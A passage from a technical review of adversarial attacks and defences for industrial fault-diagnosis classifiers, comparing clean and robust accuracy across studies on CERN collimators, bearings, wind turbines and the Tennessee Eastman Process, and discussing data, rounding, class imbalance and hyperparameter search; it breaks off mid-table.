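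Fink and colleagues suggest that the attacked windows served as extra training data. Experts had labelled only 1,689 windows, and each attacked copy adds an example with a known label. This explanation is plausible, given Tsipras and colleagues' results with small samples of MNIST, but untested, because Fink and colleagues did not vary the amount of data.

The budget may also have been small compared with the differences between the classes. At 0.06, the undefended network still withstood the attack on 87% of windows, while the undefended TCN in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark fell to 42% under its worst attack. Part of this gap arises because the CERN attack was more constrained, but a dip at one monitor and a peak at the other are also hard to hide with changes of 0.06.

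The defence at CERN also achieved less. The adversarially trained TCN lost only five points between clean data and a budget of 0.30, whereas the collimator network still lost more than 36 by 0.24. A stronger defence might have reduced clean accuracy at CERN too. Fink and colleagues mention that full adversarial training gave lower clean and robust accuracy than further training of the existing network, but give no figures.

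### Bearings that are too easy to diagnose

Most attack research on rotating machinery uses vibration recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU), made on a test rig with motor bearings whose inner ring, outer ring or balls had been deliberately damaged. These faults are very easy for networks to classify. In *Adversarial Attacks on Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, Chen and Yan (2021) trained six networks that all reached at least 99.43% clean accuracy, but PGD fooled each of them on more than 90% of samples on average. They found that adding a normalization layer made attacks less successful, but they didn't report clean accuracy with the layer, so its effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

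Other early studies used attacks computed on a substitute model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (Habibollahi Najaf Abadi, 2021) summarized the vibrations in twelve features and attacked them with FGSM. At a budget of 0.05, the attack lowered a random forest's F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, from 1.00 to 0.83, but a nearest-neighbour classifier still scored 0.99. Training with 20% attacked samples helped at every budget tested.

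Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2022), in *RES-HD*, reported up to 67.5% more "resilience" for a method that represents each sample as a very long vector and compares it with one vector per fault. They measured resilience as accuracy before the attack divided by accuracy after it, where lower is better. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 50% therefore scores better than one whose accuracy falls from 99% to 80%, so the ratio is a poor guide to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

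A defended network could lose some of its ability to diagnose new bearings and still score 99% clean accuracy on such an easy dataset. Chen and Yan used 1,000 windows of 2,048 readings for each bearing condition. At 12,000 readings a second, that many windows would fill almost three minutes without overlap, but each condition has only a few original recordings of about ten seconds each. Many windows must therefore overlap, and a random split puts near-copies of training windows into the test set.

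The largest reported gain in clean accuracy also comes from the CWRU data. *SCS-JPGD* (2025) compares ordinary and adversarial training of a convolutional network at four motor speeds, with four classes (normal and three fault locations):

| Motor speed (rpm) | Clean accuracy, ordinary → adversarial training | Accuracy under attack, ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1,730 | 79.3% → 90.3% | 4.4% → 66.7% |
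| 1,750 | 70.1% → 93.4% | 8.1% → 60.4% |
| 1,772 | 77.5% → 94.2% | 39.8% → 74.0% |
| 1,797 | 91.4% → 99.8% | 1.8% → 69.5% |

Adversarial training seems to raise clean accuracy by 8 to 23 points, but the baselines are suspiciously weak. The same paper lists four other networks with clean accuracies of 93% to 98%, and Chen and Yan's six networks all exceeded 99% on a harder task with ten classes. The undefended network was probably undertrained or had poor settings. Adversarial training uses each window twice, so the defended network may have been more accurate simply because it had more training.

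The recommended budget was 0.009 of the signal's range, or roughly 0.07 standard deviations if the range spans about eight standard deviations. At 0.05 of the range, accuracy under attack was close to zero. The paper describes its attack as a form of PGD, but the published training algorithm takes a single FGSM step. Like the TCN trained with FGSM at a single budget, the network may therefore have kept its clean accuracy only because its protection is narrow.

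The type of attack also matters for bearings because a damaged bearing vibrates at characteristic frequencies. In *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed an attack that changes the signal's frequencies to resemble those of another bearing condition. They computed it on one network and used it against others, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on signals scaled from −1 to 1. Average F1 scores fell about 13 points further than under existing attacks on the CWRU data, and 19 points further on data from their own test rig.

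In one test on the second dataset, a network scored 0.80 after transferred PGD and 0.46 after the new attack. PGD was more damaging in some cases, particularly when transferred between two similar recurrent networks. Kim et al. (2024), in *Evaluating practical adversarial robustness of fault diagnosis systems via spectrogram-aware ensemble method*, had already concluded that FGSM and PGD overestimate the robustness of these systems. These findings cast doubt on robustness measured only with transferred FGSM or PGD, but they don't show that a defence reduces clean accuracy.

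### Predicting wind-turbine faults

*Cyber-attack resilient data-driven approaches for early fault prediction system for wind turbines* (Tusher, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven months of data from a 3 MW offshore turbine in Ireland, recorded every ten minutes by its SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system. The models predict whether a fault will occur 30 minutes later, but not which fault, so they are closer to fault detectors than to fault classifiers.

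The attacks multiply the wind-speed reading by a fixed factor, either for five records in a row ("scaling") or for single records ("pulse"). At the highest intensity, 0.8, a wind speed of 10 m/s becomes 18 m/s. This is a large change, but the attacker doesn't use the model to choose it. For adversarial training, Tusher and colleagues applied both attacks to 30% of the data at an intensity of 0.6. These are the accuracies before and after this defence, with the attacks at 0.8:

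| Model | Clean | Scaling | Pulse | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98.96% → 98.97% | 96.27% → 99.01% | 96.16% → 96.12% | 96.13% → 96.09% |
| Random forest | 99.28% → 99.28% | 93.06% → 99.23% | 92.60% → 92.86% | 92.68% → 93.16% |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 94.31% → 94.32% | 80.29% → 93.68% | 80.24% → 93.73% | 80.37% → 93.67% |

Tusher and colleagues conclude that XGBoost stays above 98.9% accuracy even under severe attacks. Their figures support this for scaling attacks but not for pulse or mixed attacks, where adversarial training made no difference to XGBoost. This is hard to explain, because if XGBoost classifies one record at a time, as the paper's description suggests, it cannot distinguish a scaled record from a pulsed one, and protection against one attack should work against the other. The experiment may contain an error.

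The accuracies under attack are measured on all the test data, but the attacks changed only 40% of it. If the undefended models were as accurate as usual on the other 60%, XGBoost was about 92% accurate on the records the pulse attack changed, and the LSTM was about 59% accurate.

The LSTM improved substantially with no loss of clean accuracy. The turbine's power output and rotor speed also depend on the wind, and the attacks did not change them. A network can learn to rely on these signals when the wind speed looks wrong, and it loses little accuracy on clean data by doing so. But Tusher and colleagues trained and tested against the same two attack patterns. They also tried adding random values to the wind speed, and the defended LSTM stayed above 90% accuracy and the other two models above 98%. None of these attacks involves searching for the most harmful change, so accuracy against a determined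 attacker could be much lower.

The dataset could also hide a loss of accuracy. Only 1.1% of the records preceded a fault, so Tusher and colleagues created artificial fault records by interpolating between real ones until the two classes were the same size. They appear to have done this before setting aside the test data. If so, some test records lie between training records and are unusually easy to classify.

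They also tested a defence that passes the readings through an autoencoder before the LSTM. It lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 90.1% but kept accuracy at almost 89% under all three attacks at 0.8. Adversarial training did better both on clean data and under attack.

### Random changes as a defence

If attacked samples help because they are extra data, ordinary data augmentation might provide some robustness with less computation. Han (2025) tested this in *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, using the UCR archive of 128 time-series datasets from many fields. The defences randomly alter the input or smooth it each time the network processes it, in both training and use.

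All five defences lowered the clean accuracy of InceptionTime, a convolutional network that scored 82.3% without a defence. Smoothing lowered it least, to 81.3%. Accuracy was 77.9% with random values set to zero, 77.3% with uniform noise added to some of the values, 75.9% with Gaussian noise added to all of them, and 75.2% with whole segments set to zero.

Han then combined the five methods in two ways and compared them with established defences under six white-box attacks that could change each value by up to 0.1. The last column gives the accuracy under whichever attack did the most damage:

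| Defence | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial training | 80.7% | 50.9% |
| Defensive distillation | 80.8% | 45.7% |
| One network, random choice of method | 62.1% | 53.2% |
| Average of six networks | 83.9% | 54.3% |

The random choice reduced clean accuracy by 20 points. Averaging six networks, five with one method each and one with none, was the only defence that increased clean accuracy. In a second test, using ResNet18 and a subset of the data, averaging raised clean accuracy from 80.7% to 85.6%, while adversarial training lowered it to 80.0%.

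However, averaging several networks usually improves accuracy even without a defence. Han doesn't report the accuracy of six undefended networks averaged together, which would be the fair baseline, so we can't tell whether the augmentation helped clean accuracy or reduced the benefit of averaging.

The robustness may be partly gradient masking. Han argues that the random changes protect the network because the attacker's gradient comes from a different random draw than the final answer does. Han doesn't report results for an attack that averages the gradient over many draws to get around this.

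Adversarial training lowered InceptionTime's clean accuracy by only 1.6 points, but the training may have been weak. Han generated the training attacks with 40 steps of PGD and reports a PGD step size of 0.0005. If training also used this step size, the attacks could change a value by only about 0.02, a fifth of the test budget. That would explain the small drop in accuracy and the modest robustness.

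### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result if an experimenter changes one part of the study:

| Possible reason for the missing loss | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked samples act as extra data | Train both models on more and more real data | The defended model's advantage shrinks or becomes a loss |
| The budget is small compared with the distance between classes | Raise the training budget | Clean accuracy starts to fall |
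| The dataset is too easy to show a loss | Test on machines or operating conditions that are not in the training data | The defended model does worse than the undefended one |
| The attack was weak | Train and test with a stronger attack | Robustness requires a loss of clean accuracy |
| The baseline was poorly trained | Train both models until clean accuracy stops improving | The defended model's advantage disappears |

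The first two explanations are the main candidates for the collimator, the third fits the bearing data, and the last fits *SCS-JPGD* in particular. For the wind turbine, the weak attack is the most likely reason, although the other readings may also have made up for the false wind speed.

The first experiment would be more informative with a third model, trained on random changes of the same size as the attack. If that model gains as much clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one, the benefit comes from more varied data and doesn't depend on attacks. Han's results with noise can't settle this, because the noise was larger than the attack budget and also affected the test inputs.

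CERN would have to label more windows to run this experiment at larger sample sizes, but on the Tennessee Eastman Process, an experimenter could repeat the benchmark's adversarial training with 5, 20 and 100 runs per fault. If attacked samples can replace missing data, the loss of clean accuracy should be smallest with 5 runs, and might become a gain.

The test set also has to be large enough to detect a small loss of accuracy. Suppose exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of windows. With 296 independent windows, the 95% margin of error for the difference in clean accuracy is about ±2.3 points. Reducing it to ±1 point takes about 1,500 windows, nearly the whole collimator dataset. With so few labels, the experimenter could divide the data into several parts, then train on all but one and test on that one, repeating this for each part.

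## Which choices about data change the balance?

Before anyone trains a defence, an operator chooses which sensors the classifier reads, how long its windows are, how to scale the readings and which recorded faults to train on. On process data, researchers have measured the effect of altering the readings before classification, for example by rounding them. Most of the evidence on the number of inputs and the choice of training samples comes from images, so operators can use it to decide what to test in a plant but not to estimate the size of the effects there.

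### Sensors and window length

An attack on a linear classifier can move its score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The effect of this shift depends on how much the score varies without an attack. Suppose a classifier gives n readings the same weight w, and the readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of w√n, and the attack can move it by up to εnw, or ε√n standard deviations. At ε = 0.06, this is 0.43 standard deviations for one time step of 52 sensors and 2.4 for a window of 32 time steps.

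Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved that the adversarial vulnerability of many common neural networks grows with the square root of the input dimension, at least before training. In their experiments on images, this growth persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but weakened and eventually disappeared with stronger regularization.

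A longer window also contains more evidence of the fault, so it can help or harm. Suppose each reading averages m in a faulty plant and −m in a healthy one, and the classifier reports a fault when the readings add up to more than zero. These are the shares of faulty windows that it recognizes:

| Average reading under the fault, m | Window | No attack | ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 time step | 64% | 47% |
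| 0.05 | 32 time steps | 98% | 34% |
| 0.25 | 1 time step | 96% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 32 time steps | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If m is larger than ε, the longer window is better with or without an attack. If m is smaller, it turns a nearly useless classifier into a very accurate one, but an attacker can reverse the evidence that the accurate classifier depends on. A longer window can't lower the best possible robust accuracy, because a classifier could ignore the additional readings, but ordinary training may not produce a classifier that does.

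Pozdnyakov and colleagues tested only windows of 32 time steps, so their benchmark can't show how large this effect is for a fault classifier. In the closest experiment, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of inputs but keeps the content. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions, even on networks designed to be robust. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the network design is the cause.

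They also found that forcing one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and that the difference shrank as the resolution rose. If sensor windows behave similarly, an attacker who wants a classifier that reads long windows to answer "normal" needs little more distortion than one who wants any error.

### Correlated readings

The calculation above assumes independent readings, but a reactor's temperature now is close to its temperature three minutes ago. Suppose instead that successive readings of each sensor have a correlation of 0.9, that the correlation falls steadily for readings further apart, and that the sensors are still independent of one another. Noise then cancels much less over the 32 time steps, so the score varies more, and the attack at ε = 0.06 moves it by 0.66 standard deviations instead of 2.4. Because less of the noise cancels,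 the longer window also improves clean accuracy less.

Correlation can help the attacker if the classifier uses differences between sensors. Suppose two flow meters on the same pipe have a correlation of 0.99, and a leak between them shows up as a difference in their readings. The difference normally has a standard deviation of only 0.14. An attacker who raises one reading by 0.06 and lowers the other by 0.06 changes the difference by 0.12, or 0.85 standard deviations. Raising both by 0.06 would move their sum by 0.06 standard deviations. Using the sum instead wouldn't fix this weakness, because the sum is a poor indicator of a leak.

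Like the leak, many faults in a chemical plant disturb a balance between flows, temperatures and valve positions that normally holds closely. The number of sensors is therefore a poor predictor of a classifier's vulnerability. Whether the classifier relies on small departures from such a balance matters more.

### What a budget means in degrees

The physical size of an attack budget expressed in standard deviations depends on which data were used to calculate them. Suppose a reactor thermometer's readings have a standard deviation of 0.2 °C in normal operation and 2 °C over all the recorded faults. A budget of ε = 0.06 allows a change of 0.012 °C if it is based on the normal data, but 0.12 °C, more than half the normal standard deviation, if it is based on the fault data. Two studies could therefore both report robustness at ε = 0.06 after testing attacks that differ in size by a factor of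 ten.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues scaled every sensor to a variance of 1 but don't list the physical standard deviations, so readers need the dataset to convert the budgets into degrees or kilopascals. The crystal-alignment network at CERN rescales every window separately, so a fixed budget allows a larger physical change in windows where the signal varies more.

Standard scaling also lets the attacker change some instruments' readings by much larger physical amounts than others. If a controller holds the reactor pressure almost constant, the pressure has a small standard deviation, so ε permits only a tiny change. The same ε permits a far larger change in a chemical composition that varies widely. Neither limit is closely related to how large an error the operators would notice.

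A tester can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each sensor in physical units and converting the limits to the classifier's scale before the attack. The classifier can keep whatever scaling gives the best accuracy. Results from different plants would then be easier to compare, because the limits would not depend on the data each plant used for scaling.

### Rounding the readings

Pozdnyakov and colleagues rounded the readings to different numbers of evenly spaced levels, retrained their TCN on the result and measured its clean accuracy:

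| Number of levels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 16 | 81% |
| 32 | 82% |
| 64 | 86% |
| 128 | 87% |
| 256 | 90% |
| No rounding | 90% |

They chose 32 levels for their main comparison, so they gave up eight points of clean accuracy.

Rounding continuous readings does little to protect a linear score that adds them up. If 32 levels cover the range from −4 to 4 standard deviations, they are about 0.26 apart. When an attacker raises every reading by 0.06, most still round to the same level, but about 23% move up a full level, so the average increase is still 0.06. A linear score that adds up 1,664 readings therefore moves about as far as it would without rounding. Nakkiran's switches were different because their readings stayed well away from the point where rounding changes the result.

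The benchmark results at a budget of 0.30 fit this reasoning for some attacks but not for others. These are the accuracies with 32 levels:

| Attack | MLP | GRU | TCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 51% | 50% | 45% |
| FGSM | 19% | 39% | 29% |
| FGSM on a copied model | 43% | 45% | 37% |
| PGD | 20% | 51% | 30% |
| DeepFool | 77% | 81% | 81% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 82% | 74% | 71% |

Rounding made almost no difference to the TCN's accuracy under FGSM and PGD, which was 31% and 29% for the undefended network. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack seem to fail against rounding, but a real attacker could use FGSM instead. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that causes an error, and rounding probably erases many such changes. This may also be why rounding did well against the Carlini and Wagner attack in *AADMIP*.

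Rounding helps against smaller attacks. At a budget of 0.03, the rounded TCN kept at least 70% accuracy under all six attacks, compared with 47% for the undefended network.

### Cleaning the readings with an autoencoder

Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a simple autoencoder to recover the original readings from noisy ones, hoping it would also remove an attacker's changes. The TCN's clean accuracy was 75% when they put the autoencoder in front of the existing classifier, and 77% when they retrained the classifier on the autoencoder's output.

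This autoencoder had the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained TCN but was less protected against attacks. At a budget of 0.30, the copied-model attack reduced its accuracy to 53%, whereas no attack reduced the TCN's below 72%. An operator would have no reason to choose this autoencoder on accuracy alone.

The tests with FGSM and PGD may also have understated the damage, because PGD did less harm than the simpler FGSM on all three networks, and the copied-model attack did more harm than either. Pozdnyakov and colleagues still see potential in better autoencoders, and recommend studying how vulnerable the autoencoders themselves are.

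A better design might lose less clean accuracy, but every autoencoder learns to reproduce the main patterns in its training data and tends to remove the rest as noise. It may therefore remove the faint traces of a subtle fault.

### Adversarial training on rounded data

Pozdnyakov and colleagues then combined rounding with adversarial training. They attacked the training windows with FGSM at ε = 0.1, rounded the result and trained the classifier on it. They expected rounding to weaken the attacks enough for the network to learn from them without losing much accuracy on unattacked data. The TCN's accuracy on unattacked data was 79% with 32 rounding levels and 89% with 256, the latter one percentage point below the undefended network's.

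The next table gives the TCN's accuracy in percent under the most damaging of the six attacks at each budget. The combination is the 256-level version, judging by its scores at small budgets.

| Defence | Clean | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 55 | 42 | 31 | 19 |
| Rounding to 32 levels | 82 | 80 | 54 | 39 | 29 |
| Autoencoder | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 53 |
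| Rounding with FGSM training | 89 | 78 | 68 | 48 | 42 |
| PGD training, mixed budgets | 77 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 |

On these figures, the combination is a very good choice for small budgets. At a budget of 0.015, it is slightly more robust than PGD training and 12 points more accurate on clean data. At 0.06, it is still 12 points more accurate on clean data, but its robust accuracy is eight points lower than that of PGD training. Its robustness falls quickly at larger budgets.

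Its results for the MLP are a reason to doubt these figures. At a budget of 0.30, the defended MLP had these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 84% |
| DeepFool | 78% |
| Random noise | 62% |
| FGSM on a copied model | 52% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 48% |
| PGD | 44% |

The undefended MLP scored 46% under PGD, so at this budget the combination gave the MLP no protection against that attack. Pozdnyakov and colleagues acknowledge that the defence fails against PGD at large budgets, but for the MLP it is already weak at a budget of 0.06, where the defended model scored 54%, only seven points more than the undefended one.

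Random noise also did more damage than FGSM, which means FGSM was following an unhelpful gradient. Rounding alone does not explain this, even though its gradient is zero almost everywhere. When rounding was the only change, FGSM was the most damaging attack on the MLP and reduced its accuracy to 19%, so it must have had a useful gradient, presumably because the code skipped the rounding step when computing it.

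The FGSM training is the more likely cause. Like the TCN trained on FGSM without rounding, the MLP may have learned to recognize FGSM's regular pattern without becoming robust to other changes, which would explain why PGD still works. Rounding seems to have kept DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack from finding harmful changes, while the training kept FGSM from finding them.

Another warning sign is that the TCN's accuracy under the copied-model attack was 70% at a budget of 0.03 but 74% at 0.30. An attacker with the larger budget could make the same smaller changes, so 74% is too high. A convincing test of the combination would replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did for similar defences, and run PGD from many starting points. Until someone does this, the 78% at 0.015 is promising but could also be too high.

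### Using fewer sensors

If every weight adds to the attacker's influence, a classifier that uses fewer sensors might be harder to fool. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu tested this in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018), using linear classifiers for handwritten digits (7 against 9), ransomware and malicious PDF files. They penalised the sum of the absolute weights during training, which drives the weights of less useful inputs to zero.

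For each classifier they searched for the smallest changes that caused an error, under three ways of measuring the size of a change. They expressed each as a share of the largest possible change and averaged the three into a security score:

| Data | Inputs kept | Security compared with all inputs | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 of 784 | about 2 times | about 1.5% |
| Digits | 10 of 784 | 5 times | about 4.5% |
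| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | 2 times | very small |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | about 3.5 times | about 6% |
| PDF files | 10 of 114 | about 1.7 times | 0.3% |

Security therefore rises as the number of inputs falls. Two sentences in the paper state the reverse, but they contradict its own measurements.

Earlier studies had concluded that selecting features makes classifiers less secure, because the attacker then has to change fewer of them. Bao and colleagues object that those studies compared the total change, which tends to be larger when there are more inputs. In their own results, too, fooling the full digit classifier took three times as much total change across all pixels as fooling the one with ten pixels.

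The right measure of robustness depends on what limits the attacker. If the attacker can alter every reading slightly, the measure should be the smallest change per reading that is enough to change the classifier's output. This was ten times as large with ten pixels as with 784. If the attacker controls three transmitters and can make them report anything, using fewer sensors is dangerous because, with equal weights, three sensors determine 30% of the score in a ten-sensor classifier but only 6% in one with 52.

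The gain may also come more from the penalty than from the smaller number of inputs. The penalty limits the sum of the absolute weights, and an attack on a linear classifier can shift the score by up to ε times that sum. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that training on small FGSM attacks has approximately the same effect as penalizing the sum of the absolute gradients, which are the weights in a linear score. An engineer who picks ten sensors by hand would not necessarily get the same benefit.

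Another way to reduce the number of inputs is principal component analysis, which replaces the readings with a few combinations of them that account for most of the variation. Bao and colleagues cite work in which discarding the combinations that vary little made classifiers more robust. With the two flow meters, this would discard the difference between their readings. That would remove an easy target for the attacker, but the classifier could no longer find the leak.

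None of these measurements come from a plant. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* is closer to the problem because it alters one process variable at a time to explore how vulnerable each variable and fault type is. Such a test could help an operator decide which sensors to secure and which the classifier doesn't need.

### Rare faults

A real plant has far more data from normal operation than from any one fault, and adversarial training can make a classifier miss rare faults even more often than ordinary training does.

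An invented example shows how. Suppose a classifier uses one reading with a standard deviation of 1, which averages −1 in normal operation and +1 under a fault, and normal windows are nine times as common as faulty ones. The most accurate classifier reports a fault when the reading is above 1.10. For an attacker with ε = 0.3, the most robust classifier has its threshold at 1.57:

| | Threshold 1.10 | Threshold 1.57 |
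|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Faults recognized without an attack | 46% | 28% |
| Robust accuracy | 90.2% | 90.9% |
| Faults recognized under attack | 35% | 19% |

The second classifier misses more faults than the first, even under attack, although overall it appears to trade a little clean accuracy for a little robustness. The attack weakens the evidence in the reading, so the classifier relies more on the fact that faults are rare. If faults and normal windows were equally common, both thresholds would be zero, and accuracy and robustness would not conflict.

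*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) analyses this effect for linear classifiers and Gaussian classes. Robustness changes the relative sizes of the weights, which lowers clean accuracy even when the classes are equally common. It also changes the overall size of the weights, which widens the accuracy gap between common and rare classes. In the example, the weight on the reading falls from 2 to 1.4, while the constant that accounts for how rare faults are stays at 2.2.

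The same thing happens in neural networks trained on images. *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021) describes experiments on versions of CIFAR-10 with some classes made artificially rare. Adversarial training produced a larger performance gap between common and rare classes than ordinary training did, and robust accuracy on the rare classes was very low.

One remedy is to train with a different attack budget for each class. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves that, for linear classifiers, raising one class's budget relative to the other's reduces errors on that class and increases errors on the other, provided the imbalance isn't too extreme. The classifier in the example would recognize 39% of unattacked faults instead of 28% if it were trained with a budget of 0.6 on faulty windows and none on normal ones.

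Changing the labels may also help. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, report that better labelling during training improved robustness by 53.5%, reduced the imbalance between classes by 5.73%, and improved clean accuracy, compared with standard adversarial training.

These methods need to be evaluated with a measure that reflects accuracy on rare faults. *TAET Two Stage Adversarial Equalization Training on Long Tailed Distributions* (2025) proposes "balanced robustness" for this purpose, as a counterpart to balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes. In the example, averaging the two classes' accuracies under attack gives 65% for the lower threshold and 59% for the higher one, which reverses the ranking by overall robust accuracy.

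### Scarce, added and synthetic data

Industrial data are often scarce and of poor quality, so many fault classifiers make errors before anyone attacks them. *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification* (2024) points out that attackers also lack enough good data to train an accurate substitute for the classifier they want to fool. The paper proposes an attack that tries a series of wrong answers, chosen by the classifier's confidence, and reports that this attack beat existing ones on a benchmark and an industrial case. A shortage of data therefore gives a plant little protection against attacks.

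More training data should improve robustness, since robust classifiers need more samples than ordinary ones. Labelled faults are hard to collect, but plants record large amounts of unlabelled data. In robust self-training, one model labels this data and a second trains on all the data. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network trained this way on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 54.1% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, without the extra images. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 84.8% compared with 85.7%.

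Adding unlabelled data may work less well in a plant. Most unlabelled plant data come from normal operation, so adding them makes faults even rarer in the training set. The model that labels the data would also label many subtle faults "normal", and the model trained on those labels would learn these errors.

Adding synthetic faults would directly address the class imbalance. *Adversarial Training–Based Deep Imbalanced Learning* combines adversarial training with autoencoder-generated samples of the rare class to detect financial fraud. Plant sensor data would be harder to generate, because an artificial window has to respect mass balances and the way the controllers behave. Samples generated from three recordings of a fault also can't show how it would look at a different production rate. A process simulator could, but only as accurately as it models the fault.

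The test set should consist of real recordings set aside before any data is added, whatever the source of the additional data. Otherwise some test windows may be near-copies of training windows, as may have happened in the wind-turbine study.

### Leaving out the hardest examples

More data isn't always better. Lee and colleagues found that some training examples make adversarially trained networks less robust. They measured an example's difficulty by how often the network misclassified it during training. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with a strong automated attack called A³:

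| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 images | 87.2% | 51.8% |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.3% | 49.7% |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.7% | 53.4% |
| All images, labels softened equally | 87.0% | 52.0% |
| All images, labels softened by difficulty | 87.1% | 54.0% |

Leaving out the hardest fifth raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points but reduced clean accuracy by 2.5. Softening the labels by difficulty worked better. A softened label trains the network to give the correct class a probability of, say, 90% instead of 100%. Lee and colleagues left the easiest image's label unchanged and softened every other label, with harder images getting softer labels. This raised robust accuracy by 2.2 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also worked on three other image datasets, although clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on one of them, STL-10.

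They explain the result with a model similar to that of Tsipras and colleagues, in which hard examples contain only evidence that an attacker can reverse. During adversarial training, the network can't learn anything general from such examples, so it memorizes them. When they trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 77.6%. Adversarial training reached a clean accuracy of only 19.9% and a robust accuracy of 8.7%, which is worse than random guessing among ten classes.

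The benefit of leaving out examples depends on the perturbation budget. At 2/255, removing the hardest tenth slightly lowered both clean and robust accuracy, while softening by difficulty still raised robust accuracy by 1.5 points. A plant that defends only against small attacks would therefore have little reason to discard data.

Discarding data is also riskier for faults than for photographs. The hardest CIFAR-10 images are unusual members of classes that also have many easy examples. On the Tennessee Eastman Process, the hardest windows would probably include most of those from faults 3, 9 and 15. These make up 11% of the 28 faults, so removing the hardest tenth of the data could delete almost all their training examples. It might also delete most examples of rare faults, because a network often misclassifies faults it has rarely seen.

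Some windows are hard to classify because of how the data were prepared. If a window's label comes from its last time step, the first window after a fault begins contains 31 time steps of normal operation and one of the fault. Each run has 31 windows that mix normal and faulty time steps, and adversarial training on them might teach the network to treat normal readings as evidence of a fault. An engineer could shorten the window, leave out the mixed windows or soften their labels, and still use the rest of the recording.

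## How do training settings move the balance?

With the data fixed, an engineer still has to choose the network's hyperparameters, which are settings such as its size, how fast it learns, and how strongly to penalize large weights. The engineer fixes these before training, and training then finds the network's own parameters. In *Security Versus Accuracy*, Zhuo and colleagues searched for hyperparameters that make a fault classifier both accurate and robust. They found that models tuned this way can compete with dedicated defences.

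Some training settings only trade clean accuracy for robustness, or the reverse. Others improve the trade-off, so a model can be more robust at the same clean accuracy. Every operator benefits from a better trade-off, but settings that raise one measure by lowering the other help only operators for whom the gain matters more than the loss.

### Searching for a whole curve

Engineers usually tune hyperparameters for clean accuracy alone. Zhuo and colleagues add robust accuracy as a second objective, so they search for a set of undominated models instead of a single best model. Each trial is slow because it requires training a classifier and then attacking it. To reduce the computation, they designed a search algorithm called MMTPE, which extends the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) to several objectives and to faster, partial evaluations.

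TPE learns from the models it has already trained. Ozaki, Tanigaki and colleagues (2022), in *Multiobjective Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describe each round in these steps:

1. Put the best share γ of the trained models in a "good" group.
2. For each setting, estimate how common each value is in the good group (l) and among the remaining models (g).
3. Draw several candidate values from l and keep the one with the highest ratio l/g.
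4. Train a model with the chosen values, measure it and add it to the record.

The ratio has a precise justification. The improvement that the algorithm can expect from a value is proportional to

1 / (γ + (1 − γ) · g/l)

which is largest where l/g is largest. For a numerical setting such as the learning rate, TPE places a bell curve on each value tried so far and a broad one over the whole range, so that untried values keep some chance. The name "tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the number of units in a third layer.

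With two objectives, the models have no single order from best to worst. Ozaki and colleagues therefore fill the good group with the undominated models first, then with the models that only those dominate, and so on. If the last batch is too large for the remaining places, they pick the models that add the most hypervolume. When they estimate l, they also give each model a weight proportional to the hypervolume that the group would lose without it.

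To illustrate the selection step with invented numbers, suppose a search has trained twelve classifiers with low, medium or high weight decay, a setting that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step. The good group is the best quarter, which here is models A, B and C from the earlier trade-off curve. Model A has low weight decay, with a clean accuracy of 0.90 and a robust accuracy of 0.30. Models B and C have high weight decay, with clean accuracies of 0.85 and 0.77 and robust accuracies of 0.60 and 0.75, respectively.

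Measured from the origin, the group would lose a hypervolume of 0.015 without A, 0.024 without B and 0.116 without C. Scaled to add up to three, the weights are 0.29, 0.47 and 2.24. The algorithm adds 1 to the count of every option, so that none has a probability of zero, and converts the counts to shares:

| Weight decay | Weighted count, good group | Count, other models | l | g | l/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
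| Low | 0.29 | 4 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
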